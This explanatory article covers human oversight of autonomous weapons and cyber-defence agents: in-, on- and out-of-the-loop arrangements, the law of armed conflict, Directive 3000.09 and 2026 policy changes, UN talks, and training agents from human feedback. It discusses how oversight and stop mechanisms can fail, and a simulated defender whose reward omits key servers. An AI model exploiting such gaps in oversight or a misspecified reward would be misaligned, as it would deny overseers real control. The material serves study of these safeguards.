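# Human Oversight of Autonomous Military Agents

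## What does it mean to oversee an autonomous military agent?

Human oversight of autonomous military agents means people supervising weapons and software that choose some of their own actions in war or in the defence of military networks. An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it towards a goal, whether it is an aircraft or a program on a server. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's actions or their effects.

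Armed forces delegate decisions to machines because some attacks come too fast for people to respond, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and because soldiers are scarce. Ukraine is the usual example. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, cites Ukrainian officials who credited drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. Even there, full autonomy remains rare. Software mostly steers drones through jamming, avoids collisions or guides the last stretch of flight, while a person approves or supervises the attack. American planners expect machines to do more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026, which covers future systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it.

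### Weapons, advisers and network defenders

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area until it finds something to hit). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and its software can reportedly recognise, choose and strike a target with no operator in contact. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war, so it calls for some caution. Autonomous weapons have arguably existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could already find and destroy radar transmitters.

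A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action, and a person accepts or rejects them. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform scans video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The platform does not fire weapons itself, and people check the targets and decide which ones justify using scarce munitions.

A cyber-defence agent is software that monitors a computer network and acts against intruders. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues trained one at the American company Kitware (*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, 2026). It defends a simulated network of 16 machines against a simulated attacker, and it can monitor machines, remove malware, set up decoys or restore a machine to its original state. Nobody has put this research agent in charge of a real military network, but it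 is a convenient example because its workings are public.

That agent also illustrates a learned policy, which is a rule from observations to actions that an agent acquires through training instead of from a programmer. The Kitware agent's policy is a neural network that takes in partial information about which machines the attacker may hold and assigns a probability to each of 178 possible actions. An engineer can look for the line of code that determines when a hand-written program will disconnect a server. The neural network has no such line, because many thousands of numbers together produce its behaviour. A weapon or a decision-support system may also contain a learned policy, or it may run entirely on hand-written rules.

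### Reinforcement learning

Many such policies come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward over time become more probable. In the Kitware simulation the reward at each step is

r = −0.1(H − 1) − S − R − 10D

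where H is the number of ordinary machines the attacker holds and S the number of servers. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine at that step and D is 1 if the attacker carries out a disruptive action; otherwise each is 0. If the attacker holds three ordinary machines and one server, and the defender restores one machine, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1, or −2.2. The best possible reward is zero. Mujtaba and colleagues trained the agent for 500,000 steps, in games of 200 steps each, and discounted later rewards by one percent per step, so that a penalty 100 steps away weighed about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The agent learns to avoid whatever the formula penalises and has no other source of goals. The researchers deliberately left three important servers (authentication, database and front-end) out of the formula, and the resulting agent had no direct incentive to protect them.

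### One drone, three arrangements

Suppose a hostile drone is flying towards an army base. The base has a radar, an interceptor drone on a launcher and software that connects the two. There are three ways to run the base's defence, which correspond to the three standard categories of human involvement.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person has authorised each action. For example, a radar detects a drone, software classifies it as hostile, and a request to launch an interceptor appears on an operator's screen. The operator checks the drone's track and the camera picture, then presses a button to authorise the launch. If the operator does nothing, the interceptor does not launch and the drone gets through.

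With a human on the loop, the system acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the software classifies an object as a drone and launches an interceptor. The operator sees the same track and picture, and has an abort button. If the operator does nothing, the interceptor destroys the object, even if the software was wrong to classify it as a drone.

When a human is out of the loop, no one approves or supervises the action. A commander has switched the defence on and left. The radar, software and interceptor go through the same sequence as before, but no one is at the screen to notice if the object is a friendly aircraft.

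A slow or absent operator therefore prevents a shot when the human is in the loop, but lets the system fire when the human is on the loop. Both defaults carry risks. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor does not need human approval for each interception. The Cipher Brief defends that choice, arguing that in a mass drone attack, waiting for approval each time could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules that people set beforehand. The article gives no casualty figures for either arrangement.

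Official terms do not match these categories exactly. Just Security equates "in the loop" roughly with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and "on the loop" with its "operator-supervised" ones. But the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. An official can therefore truthfully describe the same weapon as both autonomous and supervised by a person.

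Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop also depends on what users permit the drone to do, not just on its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission while someone supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive explained that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the person in the loop. Users could change what the drone is permitted to do without building a new aircraft.

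### What the labels leave out

All three labels describe who has to act, but not how well that person understands the situation. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, written for delegates at a United Nations meeting on such weapons, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. That person is still in the loop, as is an operator who compares the track with the flight plans of friendly aircraft before pressing the same button, and the two look alike from outside.

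A quick decision based on machine data can still be a real one. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the aircraft comes from sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile after launch, yet they hold that the pilot has meaningful control. They say such control requires a conscious and informed decision, enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of a trained operator. A pilot who has trained for years and knows how the missile behaves meets much of this standard before takeoff.

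If training and testing provide part of the control, then not all of it is exercised at the moment of firing. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes this view furthest. It calls "the loop" an unhelpful construct and argues that meaningful control lies in the processes and rules that people create and enforce, rather than in a person approving each shot. This seems right as a correction to the excessive focus on the moment of firing. But the decision at that moment still matters, because people writing rules months earlier cannot foresee that an ambulance will park beside a particular target.

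### Where people can act

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* recommends tracing human judgment through a weapon's whole life cycle. The table traces it for the base's interceptor and a network-defence agent.

| Point of intervention | Interceptor drone | Network-defence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Decide what counts as success, and how much risk to other aircraft is acceptable | Decide which losses the reward penalises, and how heavily |
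| Training | Choose the practice targets and correct bad behaviour | Choose the simulated networks and attackers |
| Verification | Test with decoys, bad weather and friendly aircraft | Test on networks and attackers absent from training |
| Setting mission limits | Fix the area, the hours and the kinds of target | List the machines that the agent may not disconnect |
| Approving an action | Authorise this interception | Authorise this disconnection |
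| Stopping an action | Abort the interceptor or switch the defence off | Cancel the command or suspend the agent |
| Reviewing afterwards | Study the recordings and change the rules | Study the logs, reconnect the machine and retrain |

A decision about the objective affects everything the agent later does, but the people who make it know nothing about the particular drone or intrusion. The operator who approves or aborts an action has at least some of those facts but can affect only that action. Early oversight therefore cannot simply replace late oversight, and an early mistake may leave the operator with many bad proposals.

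People can sometimes repair an early omission later on. The Kitware researchers tried two ways of making their agent protect the servers that the reward left out. One was to add the missing priority to the reward during training. The other left the trained agent alone and blended its choices with those of a second policy, which scores each action by its effect on the priority. The probability of an action then becomes

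π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_priority

with α somewhere between 0, which leaves the trained agent as it was, and 1, which gives the second policy full control. Mujtaba and colleagues report that the first method collapsed on larger networks and that the second worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines, against several kinds of attacker. These are their own results in their own extension of a simulator, but they show that "what should the agent care about?" need not be a question for the design stage only.

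If the same simulator is used to train and verify an agent, any feature of real networks that the simulator's builders forgot will be missing from both stages, so the agent can pass without being tested on it. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a November 2025 workshop of researchers, companies and government staff on how training environments should relate to real systems, including government and critical-infrastructure networks.

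### Actions that people can undo, and actions that they cannot

The value of oversight at each of these points depends on whether someone can reverse the action. If a cyber-defence agent isolates a computer by mistake, an administrator can reconnect it. But a review after a weapon kills the wrong person may only prevent similar deaths, so human control must come before the strike to change its outcome.

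The Kitware reward formula shows how far reversibility can loosen the standard for acting. Restoring a machine interrupts service for one step and incurs a penalty of 1, while a successful disruption incurs a penalty of 10. Leaving the smaller terms aside, restoring a machine raises the expected reward whenever it has better than a one-in-ten chance of averting a disruption, so a defender can be wrong nearly nine times in ten and still be following the best policy. That may be sensible for a network, with a person on the loop who reconnects whatever the agent disconnected needlessly, but the same tolerance for false alarms would be indefensible in a system that attacks people.

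Both weapons and cyber actions can fall on either side of this line. Destroying an uncrewed drone is irreversible but may matter little. Isolating a computer is reversible, but its effects may not be. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) deals with human-supervised defence of an emulated hospital network. In a real hospital, blocking an address or cutting off a compromised machine could interrupt treatment, and an administrator could restore the connection but not the treatment time the patient had lost. Failing to act can also have irreversible effects. An agent that leaves a compromised database running to avoid interrupting its users may let an intruder copy data, and those copies cannot be retrieved.

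### What an overseer needs

To change an outcome, a person needs at least time, information, competence, authority and a working means to intervene. In the case of the base:

- Time. The operator must be able to notice the problem, decide and act before the interceptor hits.
- Information. The screen must show something that distinguishes a friendly aircraft from a hostile drone, and not merely repeat the software's verdict.
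- Competence. The operator must know what the display means, how the software tends to fail and what an abort will do.
- Authority. The rules must permit this operator to abort without first finding a superior.
- A working means. The abort command must reach the interceptor, and the interceptor must obey it.

If one condition is missing, the others are not enough. An expert who understands the situation perfectly can't intervene over a dead radio link, and a good link doesn't help someone who has two seconds too few to act. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where the person only seems to have influence, such as when a stop button malfunctions or a workplace ignores the person's input by default. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, similarly separates the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability includes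 authority, skill and awareness of the situation, while feasibility depends on whether an intervention is available and addresses the risk at hand.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people notice when they lack these things. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This finding is about how participants felt, and does not show how often a real choice would have prevented the crash.

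The five conditions are a minimum. A person who meets them can change the outcome, but may not do so, or may not improve it. For example, an operator may still accept a wrong classification because of automation bias, the habit of relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Sterz and colleagues therefore add self-control and fitting intentions to their own list. Their example is someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

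## What do law and military policy require of the human?

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither does US policy. But the law of armed conflict binds everyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack, whatever the weapon. Military policy adds further rules, which a government can rewrite much more easily than a treaty. In 2026 the US government set out to rewrite its main policy on autonomous weapons.

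### What the law asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict is the body of treaties and custom that governs conduct in war. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its basic principles as customary law. The principle of distinction allows forces to aim attacks only at combatants, civilians taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the law protects the target.

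All of these duties fall on people, since software cannot owe a duty or stand trial. Suppose medical helicopters sometimes cross the approach to the base that the interceptor drone protects. Before switching the system on, the commander has to find out whether the software can tell a helicopter from a hostile drone. If it can't, the commander has to restrict the area or the hours, keep an operator in the loop, or leave the system off. A court would judge that decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who relied on a well-tested classifier that failed in an unforeseeable way has probably not broken the law. But the software's failure would not excuse a commander who used it in heavy rain knowing that it failed in those conditions.

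The law is much less clear about how long one advance judgment lasts. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which could mean a single interception or everything the system does in one night. If each interception is an attack, someone must have assessed each one, at least in outline. If the whole night is one attack, a commander might assess it once, at dusk. The difference hardly matters over empty desert, but it matters a great deal over a city, where civilians move about and an assessment from dusk may be wrong by midnight. The duty to cancel raises a similar difficulty, since nothing can "become apparent" to a commander when no one is watching. That duty could imply a duty to keep watching, but the text doesn't settle the question.

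The law also leaves a gap in individual responsibility after an unlawful attack. Commanders are criminally liable if they fail to act when they know or should know that subordinates are committing war crimes, but a malfunctioning weapon isn't a subordinate and commits no crime. The state would still be responsible for the attack, though possibly no individual would be guilty of a crime.

### Directive 3000.09

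The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 and the Pentagon revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The requirement depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate", which a US government white paper of August 2018 called a flexible term. The paper explained that no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. "Judgment over the use of force" covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control. A commander who sets the area, the hours and the kinds of target may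 therefore have exercised enough judgment before the first launch.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets up a procedure for approving them. It does not ban them or require that a human always be in the loop, though people often describe it in those ways. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, the first two must agree again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

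Many systems never need the senior review. The table applies the 2023 rules to versions of the base's defence and to the network-defence agent.

| System | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor that can launch only when an operator has selected the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptor that launches by itself at incoming drones while an operator can abort | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a staffed base against objects |
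| The same system, set to attack people near the fence | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Interceptor that launches with no one supervising | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software agent that disconnects computers | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for supervised defence covers sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously, so a manufacturer can't avoid the review by promising that users will leave the autonomous mode off.

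Weapons that skip the senior review still have to meet the directive's other standards. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily. Testers must check that the weapon works under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get input from the operator. Testers must retest a weapon if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. People must also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These rules address an overseer's information, competence and means to intervene, but they set no minimum time for a person to react, so a weapon with a working abort button could pass even if it hits its target in two seconds.

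The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, including most decision-support software. A program that recommends a thousand targets a day falls outside the policy even if its users accept every recommendation. The main safeguard for such software is the commander's duties under the law of armed conflict, supplemented by less binding guidance on AI.

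### "Any lawful use"

In the first American change of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department on 9 January to adopt a contract policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

Anthropic, an American AI company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass domestic surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make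 the final decision to use force.

Neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them. Anthropic's contract would have been stricter than any rule the Pentagon had set for itself, which helps explain the dispute. It is fair to argue that a supplier shouldn't make military policy for an elected government, but Amodei's objection was partly about reliability, which the company that built a model is well placed to judge.

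### The April targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine is the official guidance on how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to a Bloomberg review of the new edition, reported by NDTV, a new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with later systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. This would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The document also states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

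A Pentagon official responded that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the assurance is narrower than it sounds, because the official did not define "critical", and whoever decides which decisions are critical also decides when a human must be involved. The statement also fits poorly with the Phalanx, a ship-defense gun that has had an automatic firing mode for decades, unless "AI" excludes such older software.

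The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and states that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply any.

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised a network of AI agents that would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". If those agents only advise, they fall outside Directive 3000.09, and keeping his promise depends more on practice and training than on the directive's reviews.

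### The June memorandum and the missing directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a change even if the public does not.

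On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Its job is to build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them across the armed forces. The Pentagon may therefore be expanding its use of these systems before it settles the rules for supervising them.

### What Congress proposed

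Congress writes an annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and could put the requirement of human judgment into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. Much of its text on autonomy came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to say what it entails. As Liang describes the text, covered systems would have to:

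- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way for people to intervene or terminate an action;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- operate in line with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The Pentagon would also have to keep an incident repository, a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the more useful provisions, because near misses leave no victims and get no press coverage, so other units are unlikely to learn from them without a record.

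The text would also write the existing senior review into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

This standard is more concrete than the directive's, but the same committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Even if a system allows supervision, as the standard requires, its supervisor may still have to watch several systems at once or have too little time to act. The committee also assigned much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

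The House version instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account, but leaves most of the detail to officials. This matters because officials can later loosen a directive without going to Congress, as they would have to for a statute.

Neither version was law by early December. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. By mid-November the Senate had not returned to its bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the final bill would support the new command.

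If Congress passes no final act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress, with the Democratic majorities elected in November, starts again. Reed would then be in line to chair the committee that writes the Senate's next version. So the requirements could return even if Congress drops them from this year's act, though the president would still have to sign them.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance

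In a report of 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, examined how the Pentagon applies its AI policy in practice. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, about six tenets of "responsible AI" from a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

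Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps teach the guidelines, and had filled three by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Teams treat them as important, but they do not have the force of Directive 3000.09.

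### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

America's allies use similarly flexible language. In a 2022 policy statement, the British Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or setting the limits within which a system operates. The British standard may permit much the same weapons as the American one, although it sounds firmer because it rules something out. A government could also relax it without changing the wording, by deciding that a new context calls for less involvement.

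NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the responsibility and accountability principle, members agree to use AI with appropriate levels of judgment and care, and with clear human responsibility. Governability means that people can detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The principles cover AI in general, so they apply to the decision-support and cyber systems that Directive 3000.09 omits. However, they create no approval procedure like the Pentagon's senior review.

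The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and dozens of states have since endorsed it. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. To address automation bias, it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of relying on it too much. It says little about the operator's workload or display, which may be what causes the over-reliance.

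### The United Nations talks

The main attempt to create new international law is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of governmental experts has worked on the elements of a possible agreement.

The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across a weapon's life cycle. States would have to test weapons in realistic simulations and train both operators and the chain of command to understand what the weapons can and can't do. They would also have to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This clause goes further than just requiring human approval, but it names no measures and sets no limit on acceptable bias. Stop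 Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control.

The draft's phrase does not include the word "meaningful". Campaigners noticed, and the UN's disarmament office published a programme for the group's last session that includes an event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026).

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report contains a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. References to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed after Russia, the United States and others insisted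 on changes, according to the same article. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty and is not a neutral judge of the result, but these cuts are substantial. An operator's judgment depends on being able to predict what a weapon will do, and designers determine much of the weapon's behavior long before an operator sees it.

In November the convention's members met to decide what to do with the report. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. On 21 November the members agreed that the experts would spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement",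 according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It also noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote the month before. The General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty could start talks there without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

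## Can people teach an agent what they want through feedback?

An agent trained with a hand-written reward formula learns nothing from it about whatever the designers leave out, such as the three servers in the Kitware experiment. Preference feedback lets people train an agent without writing the whole formula. They compare examples of the agent's behaviour, and a training algorithm derives a reward from their choices.

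Feedback can teach an agent things that nobody knows how to write down. It is less clear whether feedback gives a commander much control, because what the agent learns depends on who compared the examples, what they could see and which situations came up in training.

### From two clips to a policy

Suppose the army base wants its interceptor drone to approach unidentified aircraft closely enough to film them, but without seeming to attack. It is hard to write a formula for "seeming to attack". With preference feedback, training goes as follows:

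1. The drone flies many simulated approaches, at first more or less at random.
2. The software shows a person two short clips of these flights. The person picks the better one, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A training algorithm fits a reward model to the answers. This is a neural network that gives each moment of behaviour a number, and the algorithm adjusts it until the preferred clips tend to have the higher totals.
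4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
5. The new policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people can teach agents built on modern neural networks by comparing short clips of their behavior. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

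People gave feedback on less than one percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. This keeps the human workload manageable, but it also means that a reward model scored the rest.

### The mathematics of a preference

To fit the reward model, the algorithm needs a link between numbers and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If the reward model gives clip A a total of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

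P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. *RENEW* (2026) gives the same formula in a shorter form, as the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Only the difference between the clips' totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win, whatever their level.

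For each comparison, the algorithm then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick B. Adjusting the network to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons pushes the predicted rewards for preferred clips up and those for rejected clips down.

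People sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random. This lowers the 73 percent prediction to 71 percent and caps all predictions at 95 percent. Without that allowance, one mistaken answer on an obvious case could distort the whole model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. But the model uses only the differences between scores, so a high score doesn't mean that the behaviour is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. This limit matters for weapons because a rater shown two clips of unlawful attacks can choose the less bad one or decline to compare them, but can't answer that neither is acceptable.

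### Demonstrations, corrections, ratings and blocks

People can also teach an agent by demonstration. A pilot flies the approach, and the agent learns to copy it. This only works if a person can do the task, and no pilot can fly forty drones at once. An agent that has only seen good flying may also not know what to do after its first mistake, because the pilot never made that mistake. Live corrections help the agent learn to recover. The agent flies, the pilot takes over when it errs, and each takeover becomes a training example.

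Rating an agent in real time, by watching it and scoring it continuously, takes less skill than demonstrating the task. Someone who can't fly a drone may still be able to tell good flying from bad.

A person can also block dangerous actions while the agent is still learning. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an agent on a grid, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into lava loses 200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer cancels the move, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a penalty at least as large as the one for falling in. The agent becomes less likely to try again, even though it has never fallen in.

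An overseer with imperfect knowledge can still do this. Suppose the overseer's estimate of each action's value is off by at most 5 points, and the overseer blocks every action that looks more than 10 points worse than the best-looking one. The truly best action is always allowed, because it can look at most 5 points too low while a rival looks at most 5 points too high. Any other allowed action is at most 20 points worse than the best. Abel and colleagues prove the general result that a maximum error of β limits the worst permitted mistake to 4β.

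That limit applies to each action, so the losses from a series of poor actions can still add up. The overseer must also know how large their own errors can be, and they probably won't know this against an unfamiliar enemy. The researchers used a program in place of the human because they judged that a real person would slow training too much.

### What defence researchers have tried

The US Army Research Laboratory has sponsored work on several of these methods. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020), a doctoral thesis written with help from the laboratory's scientists, combines them in a scheme called the Cycle-of-Learning. A person first demonstrates the task, then corrects the agent's attempts, and later only evaluates them, doing less as the agent improves. Goecks tested it on simulated drones that had to avoid collisions and land.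 Combining demonstrations with corrections was faster and needed less data than conventional supervised learning.

In one of the thesis's experiments, Goecks rewarded the drone for acting like its supervisor. A network trained on the supervisor's demonstrations predicted what that person would do, and the drone's reward was higher the closer its own action came to the prediction. This method at least makes clear whose preferences the drone follows, but it doesn't reward the drone for flying better than the supervisor.

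In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested real-time ratings with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks. The team came from Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory, which also funded the work. Participants watched an agent learn to bowl, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent at hide-and-seek, and they moved a mouse to rate how well it was doing. The software matched each rating to what the agent had done one or two seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time.

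In the two maze games, ten minutes of ratings raised the agent's success rate by up to 30 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ratings made little difference in bowling. People who did better on tests of skills such as mentally rotating a shape also trained better agents, which suggests that armed forces would have to choose their raters carefully.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, went back to the same ratings and found that people had often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They think people at first rewarded the agent for exploring at all and later expected it to reach the goal. They therefore turned the ratings into comparisons, using only behaviour from the same five seconds, when the rater's standard had probably not changed. They treated scores that differed by no more than five percent of the scale as ties.

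With the 15 raters who had the best test scores, this method beat the original in all three games. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than the original in the treasure hunt. To get agents that did well regardless of who had rated them, Ji and Chen had to train a separate reward model for each person and combine the 50 models' outputs by majority vote. In both maze games, the resulting agents beat agents trained on a reward designed by experts.

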